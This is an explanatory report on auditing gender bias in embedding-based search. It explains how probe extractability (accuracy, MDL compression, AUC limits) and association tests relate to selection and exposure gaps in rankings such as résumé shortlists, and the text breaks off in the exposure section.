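# Whether gender and occupation information in embeddings predicts unequal allocation in search rankings

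## How embedding search ranks people and documents, and why auditors look inside the embeddings

Embedding search finds texts, images or people by comparing vectors, which are lists of numbers. A machine-learning model turns each item in a collection into a vector, called its embedding, and does the same with the searcher's query. The search engine then returns the items whose embeddings are closest to the query's. Recruiting tools, professional networks and chatbots that look up sources before answering all use this method. *Semantic Search At LinkedIn* (Borisyuk, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2026) calls embedding models built from large language models the dominant approach to large-scale search by meaning.

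An embedding of a text about a person usually contains information the searcher didn't ask for. An engineer can often recover the person's gender and occupation from it with a small classifier. People who audit search systems for discrimination would like to know whether gender being easy to recover from a model's embeddings predicts which group will lose places in the model's rankings.

Amazon scrapped a recruiting tool after the tool learned to mark down résumés that contained the word "women's" or came from graduates of two women's colleges, as Seyedsalehi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2025) recount in *Understanding and Mitigating Gender Bias in Information Retrieval Systems*.

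### From a biography to a vector

Suppose a recruiter searches a few thousand candidate biographies for "engineer". A keyword system looks for the word itself, so it misses a candidate whose biography mentions only designing bridges. *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a question about the "bad guy" in *The Lord of the Rings*, where the passage that answers it uses the word "villain" instead.

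Embedding models avoid this by placing texts with similar meanings near one another. *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (Baidya, 2026) describes the steps. The model splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes for each token a vector that depends on the tokens around it. It then pools these into a single vector, often by averaging them. The pooled vector has the same length whether the biography is two lines or two pages long. In Google's model, that length is 3,072 numbers, according to *Gemini Embedding* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2025).

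A vector of fixed length cannot preserve all the information in a text equally well. *MultiContrievers* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a biography of Mary Somerville, which will mention mathematics and astronomy, Scotland, women's suffrage and the fact that she was a woman. Each of these matters to some query, and which is easiest to recover from the vector depends on how the developers trained the model. The vector can encode gender even if nobody labels the training texts by gender, because pronouns and first names are already in the text.

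### Scoring, sorting and cutting

A dense retriever is a model that embeds queries and documents separately and ranks the documents by how similar their vectors are to the query's. Because a biography's vector does not depend on the query, the operator can compute it once and store it, and the model only has to embed the query when a recruiter searches. Karpukhin and colleagues, whose retriever covered 21 million Wikipedia passages, note that this requires a simple scoring rule. A network that compared the query and the document in full would be more expressive, but the operator could not compute its results in advance.

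The usual rule is the dot product: multiply the two vectors number by number and add up the products.

$$s(q,d) = f(q)\cdot f(d) = \sum_i f_i(q)\,f_i(d)$$

Here *q* is the query, *d* is the document and *f* is the embedding model. Some systems use separate encoders for queries and documents, but the arithmetic is the same. The following example uses invented two-number embeddings, with (0.8, 0.6) for "engineer".

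| Biography | Embedding | Dot product with the query |
|---|---|---|
| Designs bridges for a road authority | (0.9, 0.4) | 0.72 + 0.24 = 0.96 |
| Writes control software for turbines | (0.7, 0.5) | 0.56 + 0.30 = 0.86 |
| Runs a structural testing laboratory | (0.5, 0.75) | 0.40 + 0.45 = 0.85 |
| Teaches French at a secondary school | (0.3, −0.1) | 0.24 − 0.06 = 0.18 |

The system sorts the scores and cuts the list at *k*, the number of results it will show or pass on. With *k* = 2, the bridge designer and the turbine programmer make the shortlist. The head of the laboratory misses it by a hundredth of a point and is excluded, just as the French teacher is. Many systems use cosine similarity, which divides the dot product by the lengths of the two vectors so that only their direction counts. In this example, it would swap the top two but not change who is on the shortlist.

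Since the score is a sum, it combines the evidence for different requirements into one number. In LinkedIn's people search, Das, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that a strong match on one part of a query could hide a failure on another (*Efficient GPU Retrieval for Semantic Search*). In the same way, gendered wording in a biography could raise or lower its score for "engineer" if the query's vector leaned toward one gender.

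Das and colleagues describe a first stage that uses embedding similarity to reduce hundreds of millions of profiles to a few thousand, which later stages can only reorder. Borisyuk and colleagues report that the first stage of LinkedIn's search keeps 1,000 of as many as 1.3 billion documents, and a small language model then re-scores the top 250. At peak load, the average number re-scored falls to 130, so the first stage's ordering matters more. LinkedIn's first-stage score also includes features besides the embedding, such as how popular a profile is and how near it is to the searcher in the network.

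Hiring software can work the same way on a smaller scale. In *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025) interviewed several corporations that use language models in hiring and based their test pipeline on the answers. In this pipeline, an embedding model ranks résumés against a job posting, and only the top *n* advance to the next stage.

### What a group can lose

Researchers divide the harms of such systems into two kinds. *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) adopts definitions under which a system does allocational harm when it distributes resources or opportunities, such as credit or jobs, unfairly between social groups. It does representational harm when it shows some groups in a worse light than others, demeans them or fails to recognise that they exist. A place on a recruiter's shortlist is a resource because a place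 given to one candidate is closed to the rest. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (2023) counts an image search for "doctor" that returns more men than women as a representational harm because the concern is what viewers come to believe about a group, and the people in the pictures have not applied for anything.

Researchers differ on what counts as allocational harm. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) describes representational harms as often upstream of allocational ones, and it has a separate category, capability fairness, for models that perform better for one group than for another. In *MultiContrievers*, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues instead use "allocational fairness" for the difference in retrieval quality between queries about women and queries about men. It is reasonable to call both unequal ranking of people and unequal retrieval quality allocational bias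 if the term covers any unequal distribution of something scarce, including accurate service. But an engineer who drops off a shortlist and a searcher who gets poor answers about female politicians suffer different losses, and a measure that predicts one may not predict the other.

A skewed ranking is not always biased. Chen, de Rijke and Eickhoff (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Gender Sensitivity in Dense Retrieval Models*, point out that a search for "ovarian cancer" should favour documents about women. But for "how to become CEO", swapping male for female wording in an otherwise identical document should not change the ranking. "Engineer" is likewise a gender-neutral query, meaning one whose right answer does not depend on gender.

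Research on bias in language technology often cites hiring as a reason for concern, but it was slow to measure anything like hiring. Blodgett and colleagues surveyed 146 papers and found that 30 named allocational harm as a motive, but only four proposed a technique for measuring or reducing it. Papers on embeddings were especially likely to suggest an effect on résumé filtering without measuring it. One of the four papers that proposed a technique, *Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019), studied how classifiers that predict occupation from online biographies treat men and women. In *Do Prevalent Bias Metrics Capture Allocational Harms from LLMs?*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2024) object that all four papers study occupation classification, which differs from how employers allocate jobs. They instead model allocation as a recruiter faces it, with a fixed quota of *k* places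 and a much larger pool of candidates.

### Measuring the vectors or measuring the search

An auditor can start checking the recruiter's system by examining the stored vectors, which doesn't require running any searches, or by searching for "engineer" and seeing who ranks highest. With the search results, the auditor can, for example, compare the share of each group that reaches the top *k* (the selection gap) or the attention each group can expect from its ranks (exposure).

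Intrinsic bias is measured in the embeddings themselves, and extrinsic bias in the decisions of a system that uses them. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of each. An embedding space shows intrinsic bias if male words lie nearer to career words and female words lie nearer to family words. A hiring classifier shows extrinsic bias if it wrongly rejects qualified women more often than qualified men.

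The career-and-family example is an association test, which measures whether the words or images of one group lie closer to certain concepts than those of another. Auditors can also train a probe, a small classifier that predicts an attribute, such as gender, from the embeddings while the embedding model stays frozen. Extractability is how easily the probe does this, based on both its accuracy and the number of examples it needs. Compression is a common score for it. The two kinds of measure can give different results. For example, gender may be very easy to recover from a set of engineers' biographies even though the word "engineer" lies no closer to the men's biographies than to the women's.

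*A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs* (2025) describes intrinsic biases as independent of any downstream task. An auditor can therefore use the same intrinsic measure in different applications, but someone has to show that it predicts outcomes in them. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues wrote in 2020 that researchers had "assumed, but not confirmed" the relationship between intrinsic measures and measures of bias in downstream tasks.

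### What a working forecast would save

Many products can use the same embedding model. Lee and colleagues present theirs as a source of vectors that a customer can compute once and then use for classification, clustering, ranking and retrieval. The developer of such a model cannot foresee every search tool built on it, let alone audit each one. If a measurement of the embeddings predicted unequal rankings, all those customers could learn of the risk at once.

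Direct evidence about outcomes is also hard to get. To measure the recruiter's search properly, an auditor needs realistic queries, a judgment of which candidates are suitable, and each candidate's gender. Seshadri and colleagues say that human preferences are expensive and cannot be collected quickly enough to guide model development, especially when the judges must be human-resources staff. For *MultiContrievers*, the researchers had to annotate their own set of search queries by gender.

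A probe takes little computing by comparison, because the vectors are already on disk and the classifier trained on them is small. But it needs labelled texts, which are scarce. *MultiContrievers* hand-labelled 20 random examples from each candidate dataset and kept only the two datasets whose labels agreed with the hand labels more than 80% of the time.

Auditors may also lack access to the embeddings. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026) compares audit tools that work on a model's outputs, which it says is the level regulation targets. It leaves out intrinsic benchmarks partly because they require access to the embeddings. A company choosing an embedding model should have little trouble getting that access, since it is paying for the vectors. A rejected applicant or a researcher outside LinkedIn is much less likely to have it.

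Cyberey and colleagues say a bias measure should give a higher score where the disparity in outcomes is greater. They distinguish two uses for it in an audit, choosing between candidate models and deciding whether a model meets a required threshold. The second is harder because ranking models correctly isn't enough. To pass or fail a single model, an auditor has to know how much inequality goes with a given score and trust that the relation will hold for a model nobody has tested yet.

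### Three separate questions

The claim that gender information in embeddings "predicts" unequal rankings can therefore mean several things, and evidence for one meaning may do little to support the others.

1. *Do models with higher extractability produce more unequal rankings?* To find out, a researcher probes many models, runs the same searches on all of them and checks whether the readings and the gaps rise together. A company choosing a model for the recruiter's search could use a reliable correlation without knowing what causes it.

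2. *Does removing the attribute remove the inequality?* This is a question about cause, and a researcher can put it to a single model. A removal test deletes gender from the embeddings, runs "engineer" again and compares the two shortlists. The inequality might well survive. If the women's biographies in the collection are shorter or describe fewer projects, they will still score lower after the deletion. It is also possible for removal to close the gap in every model while extractability barely differs between models, in which case a comparison across models would find no correlation.

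3. *Does a low reading certify a model as safe?* Here the auditor wants to approve the recruiter's system without testing its rankings at all. Even a strong correlation would not be enough, because it leaves room for exceptions, and the exception that matters is a model with a low reading and a badly skewed shortlist. Among the risks of relying on untested measures, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues named a false sense of security about progress as one of the largest.

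Published studies disagree about whether bias in embeddings predicts bias in applications, as the titles *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020) and *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models* (2025) show. Much of the disagreement comes from studies using the same names for different measurements.

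## How extractability is measured

To measure how easily a classifier can recover gender from the recruiter's stored vectors, an auditor needs a gender label for each biography. The auditor trains the classifier, called a probe, on some of the vectors and tests it on the rest. The simplest score is accuracy, the share of test biographies that the probe labels correctly.

Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys (2026) ran a test of this kind on nine embedding models in *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment*. They used FairCVdb, a synthetic set of 24,000 résumés balanced between men and women. Their classifier identified gender correctly for 96.9% to 99.5% of candidates, depending on the model. With names, pronouns and titles removed from the biographies, its accuracy was 74.5% to 80.2%, compared with 50% for guessing. The classifier also received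 some structured data, such as education and experience, so some of this accuracy may come from that data rather than the embeddings.

Results like these show that the vectors encode gender, but the scores differ little between models. On the full biographies, a plain average of GloVe word vectors reached 97.6% and OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large reached 99.5%.

### Accuracy and memorisation

High accuracy can also reflect the probe more than the embeddings. Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that a flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from a representation that preserves all the information in its input.

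Hewitt and Liang (2019) checked probes with a control task that can be solved only by memorisation. Their probes predicted a word's part of speech from its vector in ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they randomly assigned a part of speech to each word in the vocabulary and used it wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might count as a verb throughout. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

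| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes look equivalent on the real task, but the second can memorise almost anything. Selectivity can also change which representation looks better. ELMo's first layer had higher accuracy than its second (97.2% to 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 to 31.4).

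A good control lets the probe use the same shortcut it might be using on the real task. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) assigned one random label to each position in a chain of reasoning, because the shortcut there was a state's position. For biographies, an auditor might assign a random label to each first name and check whether the probe learns those labels as easily as it learns gender.

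Control tasks also have problems. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that prompts the language model instead of training a classifier on its vectors. The method scored 74.48% on the control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real one. That gap, called selectivity, made it the worst probe in the comparison, although another test had suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on random labels comes from the probe alone. Word vectors encode which word they stand for, which also helps with the control task.

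### Counting bits instead of correct answers

In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) proposed a score that reflects both a probe's accuracy and the effort needed to reach it. They treat probing as a communication problem in which Alice has the embeddings and labels, Bob has only the embeddings, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible.

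If Alice and Bob share a probe, Alice can use fewer bits to send the labels it predicts well. A label to which the probe gives probability *p* takes −log₂ *p* bits, which is 1 bit at 50% and about a tenth of a bit at 93%. If the probe is confidently wrong and gives the true label a probability of only 1%, that label takes 6.6 bits.

The comparison point is the uniform code, which ignores the embeddings and treats every label as equally likely. For *n* labels in *k* classes, its length is

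$$L_{\text{uniform}} = n\log_2 k.$$

With two classes, that is one bit per label. The online code then works as follows.

1. Alice sends the first block of labels with the uniform code, since nobody has a probe yet.
2. Alice and Bob each train a probe on that block. They have agreed on the design, the random seed and the training procedure, so they end up with identical probes and Alice never has to send hers.
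3. Alice uses the probe to send the second block.
4. Both retrain on all the labels sent so far, and Alice sends the third block with the new probe. They repeat this until Bob has everything.

If the blocks end at positions *t*₁, *t*₂ and so on up to *t*ₛ = *n*, and *q*ᵢ is the probability that a probe trained on the first *t*ᵢ examples gives to a label, the total length is

$$L_{\text{online}} = t_1\log_2 k+\sum_{i=2}^{S}\;\sum_{j=t_{i-1}+1}^{t_i}\log_2\frac{1}{q_{i-1}(y_j\mid x_j)},$$

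where *x*ⱼ is the embedding of the *j*th biography and *y*ⱼ is its label. Compression is the uniform length divided by the online length, and a higher value means that the attribute is easier to extract.

Suppose the recruiter has 1,000 biographies, half by men and half by women. The costs per label below are invented.

| Block | Examples the probe has trained on | Bits per label | Bits for the block |
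|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 labels | 0 | 1.00 | 100 |
| Next 100 | 100 | 0.50 | 50 |
| Next 200 | 200 | 0.25 | 50 |
| Last 600 | 400 | 0.10 | 60 |
| Total | | | 260 |

The uniform code would use 1,000 bits, so compression is 1,000 / 260, or about 3.8. Suppose the probe learns more slowly on a second embedding model, where the code uses 0.9 bits per label in the second block and 0.7 in the third before it also reaches 0.1 in the last. The total rises to 390 bits and compression falls to about 2.6. An accuracy test on the last block could easily show no difference between the two models.

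Voita and Titov tested their score on Hewitt and Liang's control task. On ELMo's lowest layer, the probe was more accurate on the random labels (96.3%) than on the real parts of speech (93.7%). The online code gave the opposite result, with 302 kilobits for the random labels and 173 for the real ones. They repeated the comparison on this layer with ten probe designs. Accuracy was higher on the random labels in eight of them, but the code was shorter for the real labels in all ten. Changing the random seed also changed accuracy enough to swap the order of ELMo's two upper layers.

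They also compute the length with a second code, the variational code, which explicitly includes the bits Alice needs to send the probe's weights. The two codes gave consistent results in their experiments. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that other research has found the variational code less precise. The studies of gender described below use the online code, which needs only an ordinary probe.

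Compression is related to mutual information, which measures how much knowing the embedding reduces uncertainty about the label. Mutual information limits how many bits Alice can save on average compared with a code that uses only the class frequencies. But an embedding can contain all the information about gender and still score poorly if the probe needs many examples to learn to extract it.

The score also depends on the number of labels. If the recruiter's collection grew to 10,000 biographies and the extra 9,000 labels cost 0.1 bits each, the online length would be 1,160 bits and compression would rise to 8.6, even though the embeddings were the same. The size of the first block matters too, because its labels can't be compressed. With the original 1,000 biographies, the first block limits compression to 10. Voita and Titov's first block is only 0.1% of the data, which allows a much higher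 limit. Compression values are therefore only comparable between models tested on the same labelled texts, divided into the same blocks.

### Lopsided and correlated labels

Unbalanced labels raise compression even when the probe learns nothing from the embeddings. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues used two sets of labelled biographies in *MultiContrievers*. In the one from Wikipedia, 85% of the subjects are men. A probe that ignored the embedding and always gave "man" a probability of 85% would need

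$$-0.85\log_2 0.85-0.15\log_2 0.15\approx 0.61$$

bits per label. The uniform code needs 1 bit, so this probe already reaches a compression of about 1.64. Their other set, Bias in Bios, is 55% male, and there the same trick gives only 1.007.

Rare classes cause a similar problem. The Wikipedia data include about 180 people with non-binary labels among some 6 million examples, and Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues warn that an extra class with very few examples can change the results considerably. Going from two classes to three lengthens the uniform code from 1 bit to 1.58 bits per label. The online length would hardly change, so compression would rise by more than half.

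An auditor can avoid both distortions by using a code based on class frequencies as the baseline and dividing its length by the online length. Voita and Titov mention this code as another trivial baseline. If a probe needed 0.26 bits per label on the Wikipedia biographies, compression would be 3.8 against the uniform code and 2.3 against the frequency code.

The correlation between gender and occupation is a harder problem. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways a probe can succeed. In imputation, the probe recovers one attribute and infers the other from it. In conditional leakage, the embedding contains further information about the second attribute, even among people who share the first.

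They use the AUC, another common score for probes. Take one man and one woman at random: the AUC is the probability that the probe gives the man the higher score for "man", with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Suppose 80% of the men in a collection and 30% of the women are engineers, and everyone else is a teacher. A rule that guesses "man" for every engineer has an AUC of

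$$\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,|0.8-0.3|=0.75.$$

A gender probe that scores 0.75 on this collection may therefore have learned only who is an engineer. The auditor can check this by computing the AUC separately for engineers and for teachers. Conversely, He and colleagues erased an attribute from image embeddings in the usual way, across the whole dataset, and could still recover it within groups in all four models they tested.

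For the recruiter's search, the extractability of gender within an occupation is more relevant, because the top candidates for "engineer" should mostly be engineers. In *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022) probed a set of biographies with equal numbers of men and women in every occupation, so that occupation alone would not help the probe predict gender.

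### Differences between encoders

Even on this balanced set, Orgad and colleagues measured a gender compression of 5.61 for a copy of the language model RoBERTa with random weights, compared with 10.12 for the trained model. The untrained copy presumably scores so high because the biographies contain gendered words like "she" and "his", which remain distinguishable after passing through random weights. The sensible baseline for a trained model is therefore the score of its untrained copy, which can be well above 1, the score of a probe that learns nothing.

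Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025), in *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations*, made this comparison for every layer of several encoders, using the 396,347 biographies in Bias in Bios. They tested versions of BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, and JINA Embeddings, a model that developers often use for retrieval. (Their text defines compression with the online length on top, but the values they report only make sense with the uniform length on top.)

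In Zakizadeh and Pilehvar's models, compression fell through the earlier layers, dropped below the untrained copy's level, and then rose to its highest value in the last layer. BERT-base ended at 23.47 and BERT-large at 23.08, which means the probe needed about 0.04 bits per label. RoBERTa-base scored lower than either. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar conclude that larger models tend to store more gender information, but the final scores of the two BERT models give little support for that.

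They define a model as gender-biased at a given layer if its compression exceeds the untrained copy's by more than some threshold. This definition is much broader than unequal ranking, because a model would meet it by preserving pronouns better than a random network does, whether or not any search result changed.

They then applied four debiasing methods. The most effective was counterfactual data augmentation, which alters the gendered words in the training text, but only when they used it to train the model from the start. This lowered BERT-large's last-layer compression from 23.08 to 11.98, while applying it to the finished model lowered compression only to 20.34. Applying extra dropout (switching off random parts of the network during training) to the finished BERT-base raised its compression from 23.47 to 24.63. It also slightly improved the model's score on CrowS-Pairs, a test of stereotyping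 in a model's outputs, from 58.02 to 57.25, where 50 is ideal.

Training the models to predict occupation, without any attempt at debiasing, lowered compression in every model, often below the untrained baseline. Orgad and colleagues also saw compression drop in RoBERTa, from 10.12 to 4.12. An auditor who probes the public version of a model may therefore get a very different score than they would from the recruiter's adapted version.

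Extractability also depends on which vector is probed. *Vectors Are Not Neutral* (2026) describes a language model trained to make patients' recorded gender harder to recover from the last token's vector. A probe's accuracy on that vector fell from 76.9% to 70.0%, but gender remained almost perfectly recoverable from a vector pooled over the text, which the training had not targeted. For a search audit, the vector to probe is the one the system compares with the query.

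### What association tests measure

The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) also produces a number from embeddings, but it doesn't measure extractability. *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018) illustrates it with two sets of target words, *S* (math, algebra, geometry, calculus) and *T* (poetry, literature, symphony, sculpture), and two sets of attribute words, *A* (he, man, brother and so on) and *B* (she, woman, sister and so on). For each target word *c*, the test asks whether its vector is closer on average to the male words or the female ones:

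$$g(c)=\operatorname*{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(c,a)-\operatorname*{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(c,b).$$

It then compares the two sets of targets:

$$\text{effect size}=\frac{\operatorname*{mean}_{s\in S}g(s)-\operatorname*{mean}_{t\in T}g(t)}{\operatorname*{std\,dev}_{c\in S\cup T}g(c)}.$$

A positive value here means that the mathematical words lean male relative to the artistic ones.

Two variants are common. The contextual version, CEAT, is used for newer language models, in which a word has a different vector in every sentence. It samples one vector for each word, computes the effect size, repeats this many times, and combines the results. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Distilled Language Models via Counterfactual Role Reversal* (2022) used the default of 10,000 samples. The single-category version, SC-EAT, measures whether a single set of targets is closer to *A* or to *B*. *VEAT Quantifies Implicit Associations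 in Text-to-Video Generator Sora* (2026) adapts SC-EAT to videos.

A probe can use any pattern that separates the groups, while an association test compares only their average closeness to the chosen concepts. Suppose every man's biography has the embedding (1, 0.5), every woman's has (−1, 0.5), and the query "engineer" has (0, 1). A probe can predict gender perfectly from the first number. But the cosine similarity with "engineer" is 0.45 for everyone, so an association test finds no difference between the groups. In this respect, the association test is closer to what a search engine computes, since search scores also depend on similarity to a concept.

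Different measures of gender information also disagree on real embeddings. *Lipstick on a Pig* (2019) examined word embeddings after debiasing methods had removed the direction that separates male from female words. Words strongly associated with one gender before debiasing were still easy to group by gender afterwards. Orgad and colleagues compared RoBERTa models trained to predict occupation, some from original biographies and others from biographies without names and gendered words. Compression, which is higher when gender is easier to extract, was 4.12 for models trained on the original biographies and 1.70 for the others. CEAT, which measures stereotypical associations in embeddings, was nearly the same for both, at 0.22 and 0.23.

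Association tests are also sensitive to the choice of words. *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* (2019) shows that with a single word in each target set, the effect size is always 2 or −2, its most extreme values. A result near zero is weak evidence that a stereotype is absent because, according to *Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings* (2024), WEAT can confirm that a particular stereotype exists in a model but cannot rule it out.

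### When a weak probe means nothing

A low probe score is hard to interpret for a different reason, which *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (Hai and Li, 2026) derives mathematically. Researchers often test probes on matched pairs such as "He is a doctor" and "She is a doctor", where every text carries a gender marker. Many sentences in ordinary text carry none, so a probe has much less information about gender to detect. A low score on such text could mean that the model encodes little about gender, or only that few of the texts mentioned it.

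Their theory describes a set of texts with two numbers. The first, α, is the share of texts that carry a marker. The second, *s*, is the distance between the male and female clusters of marked texts, in units of the spread within each cluster. Unmarked texts lie midway between the two clusters and contain no information about the label. The best AUC that any probe can reach is then

$$\text{AUC}_{\max}=\alpha^2\,\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{s}{\sqrt2}\right)+2\alpha(1-\alpha)\,\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{s}{2\sqrt2}\right)+\tfrac{(1-\alpha)^2}{2},$$

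where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

Each term covers one kind of pair. With probability α², both texts carry a marker and the probe can use the full distance *s*. If only one does, the distance is half as large. If neither does, the probe can only guess at random. When the clusters are very far apart, both values of Φ are close to 1 and the formula reduces to 1 − (1 − α)²/2. If 30% of texts are marked, this gives 1 − 0.49/2 = 0.755. The table compares this case with one where the clusters overlap heavily.

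| Share of texts with a marker | Best AUC, clusters far apart | Best AUC, *s* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.000 | 0.760 |
| 50% | 0.875 | 0.634 |
| 30% | 0.755 | 0.581 |
| 10% | 0.595 | 0.527 |

An AUC of about 0.59 could thus come from a model that separates men from women almost perfectly when a tenth of the texts mention gender, or from one that separates them poorly when a third do.

Hai and Li tested the formula on six models: four sizes of GPT-2, BERT-base and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For each of four attributes (gender, race, religion and age), they wrote 340 matched pairs of English sentences and mixed them with randomly labeled unmarked sentences. When every sentence had a marker, the AUC was 1.000 for all 24 combinations of model and attribute. When 30% had markers, the AUC fell to between 0.67 and 0.73, slightly below the predicted maximum of 0.755, as expected from probes trained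 on only 300 sentences. Across the full range of α, the prediction was typically off by 0.015.

The estimated distance *s* varied widely even among perfect scores on matched pairs. Gender in Qwen and age in the largest GPT-2 both scored 1.000, but *s* was about 8 for the first and about 40 for the second. Hai and Li therefore advise against ranking models by such tests. Their template sentences also exaggerated the distances. When they had another model paraphrase the sentences more naturally, *s* fell by about half, and by more for gender in Qwen, from 8.3 to 2.8.

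A more powerful probe did not help either. The formula limits every kind of classifier under the same assumptions, and in 72 tests on real models the nonlinear probes usually did worse than the linear one. The evidence conflicts on which layer to probe. On mixed texts, Hai and Li never got their best result from the last layer of BERT-base, whereas Zakizadeh and Pilehvar found gender most extractable there. The two papers used different texts and scores, so each could be right for its own setting.

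The weakest assumption is that unmarked texts are neutral. Hai and Li trained a probe only on marked sentences, then applied it to unmarked ones about 16 occupations dominated by men or by women. The probe distinguished male-dominated from female-dominated occupations with an AUC of 0.69 to 0.87, depending on the model. In real biographies, where occupation and gender are correlated, counting pronouns and names would therefore understate how much gender information a probe can use. When Hai and Li made 75% of the labels on unmarked sentences follow the stereotype, the AUC no longer fell towards 0.5 as markers became rarer, but levelled off at 0.64 to 0.69.

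For an auditor who wants to certify a model, the most useful result is a detection threshold. By chance alone, the AUC on *n* test texts varies around 0.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.058 when *n* is 100. An AUC of 0.55 on such a sample is therefore no evidence of anything. When the signal is weak, the smallest share of marked texts at which an audit can work is approximately

$$\alpha^*\approx\frac{2.05\,(z_{1-\delta}+z_{1-\gamma})}{s\sqrt n},$$

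where δ is the accepted risk of a false alarm, γ is the accepted risk of missing a real signal, and *z* is the corresponding point on the normal curve. With a 5% risk of a false alarm, a 20% risk of a miss and *s* = 1, about half of the texts must carry a marker if the auditor has 100 of them. With 10,000 texts, 5% is enough. Larger distances help only up to a point: with 300 texts, Hai and Li put the minimum at 5% to 6% however far apart the clusters are.

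Audits can also detect gender information where there is none. Hai and Li ran their procedure on pure noise, averaging five rounds of cross-validation, in which the probe is trained and tested on different parts of the data each time. When they treated the rounds as independent, the test gave a false alarm in 22% to 37% of cases instead of the intended 5%. They corrected this by assuming a standard deviation 1.4 times as large, which roughly doubles the number of texts an auditor needs.

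Below the threshold, they recommend reporting a null result as "underpowered" rather than "unbiased". If the recruiter's auditor expects markers in a tenth of the texts and wants to detect a separation as small as *s* = 1, the formula gives a minimum of about 2,600 test texts, or about 5,100 with cross-validation. If the auditor has only 300 and the probe detects no gender information, the model may still encode it.

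## How unequal allocation in a ranking is measured

Suppose the recruiter's search for "engineer" returns ten equally qualified candidates, and all five men rank above all five women. Most researchers would call this gender bias, but they use the term for at least four different measurements. The table applies each to this list, assuming every biography contains pronouns of only one gender.

| Measure | What it compares | What counts as fair | Result for this list |
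|---|---|---|---|
| Selection gap at *k* | Share of each group's members who reach the top *k* | Equal shares | At *k* = 5, 100% of the men and 0% of the women |
| Exposure gap | Average attention each group can expect from its ranks | Equal attention, or attention in proportion to merit | 0.59 for the men, 0.32 for the women |
| Performance gap | Retrieval quality for queries about women and queries about men | Equal quality | Undefined, because the query is about neither |
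| Gendered wording | Male and female words in the retrieved texts | Equal amounts | All male in the top five, balanced over the top ten |

### Who reaches the shortlist

The selection gap is the easiest of these to compute:

$$\text{gap}_k=\frac{\text{men in the top }k}{\text{all men}}-\frac{\text{women in the top }k}{\text{all women}}.$$

The selection gap depends heavily on *k*. In the list above, it is 20 percentage points at *k* = 1, 100 points at *k* = 5 and zero at *k* = 10, so a gap reported without its *k* means very little.

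The norm behind the measure is demographic parity, under which every group should have the same selection rate. A weaker version, known to American employers as the four-fifths rule, says the selection rate of the underrepresented group should be at least 80% of the other group's. *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (Emelianov, Gast and colleagues, 2020) traces this rule to guidelines that four federal bodies adopted in 1978.

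With few candidates, a ranking can break the four-fifths rule by chance. If the five men and five women in the list alternated, starting with a man, the top five would include three men and two women, giving rates of 60% and 40% and a ratio of 0.67. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), which examines applications to clients of the hiring-software company pymetrics, therefore uses two criteria: a ratio below 0.8 and a *z*-score above 1.96, the usual threshold for statistical significance. By the standard test for two proportions, the alternating list has a *z*-score of only 0.63, while the list with all the men on top has 3.16. Very few positions in the study showed a disparity against men or women that met both criteria.

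A second version of the selection gap counts only qualified candidates. It follows the norm of equal opportunity, which holds that a qualified woman should be as likely to get a place as a qualified man. Suppose four of the five men and one of the five women were qualified, and the system shortlisted exactly those five candidates. The ordinary gap would be 60 points (80% against 20%), but the gap among qualified candidates would be zero. This version relies on accurate labels of who is qualified. If the labels came from past hiring decisions that undervalued women, the gap could be zero even if the system had learned to undervalue them too.

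### Small differences in score, large differences in attention

Selection is all or nothing, but a recruiter who reads down a list will look harder at the first name than at the fifth. Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, define exposure by the share of users who examine each position. If *v*ⱼ is that share for position *j*, and *P*ᵢⱼ is the probability that the system puts candidate *i* there, then

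$$\text{Exposure}(i)=\sum_j P_{ij}\,v_j.$$

A group's exposure is the average exposure of its members. Researchers often lack data on which results users examine, so they estimate each member's exposure as 1/log₂(1 + rank), which gives 1 for first place, 0.63 for second, 0.39 for fifth and 0.29 for tenth. These weights produce the averages of 0.59 and 0.32 in the table.

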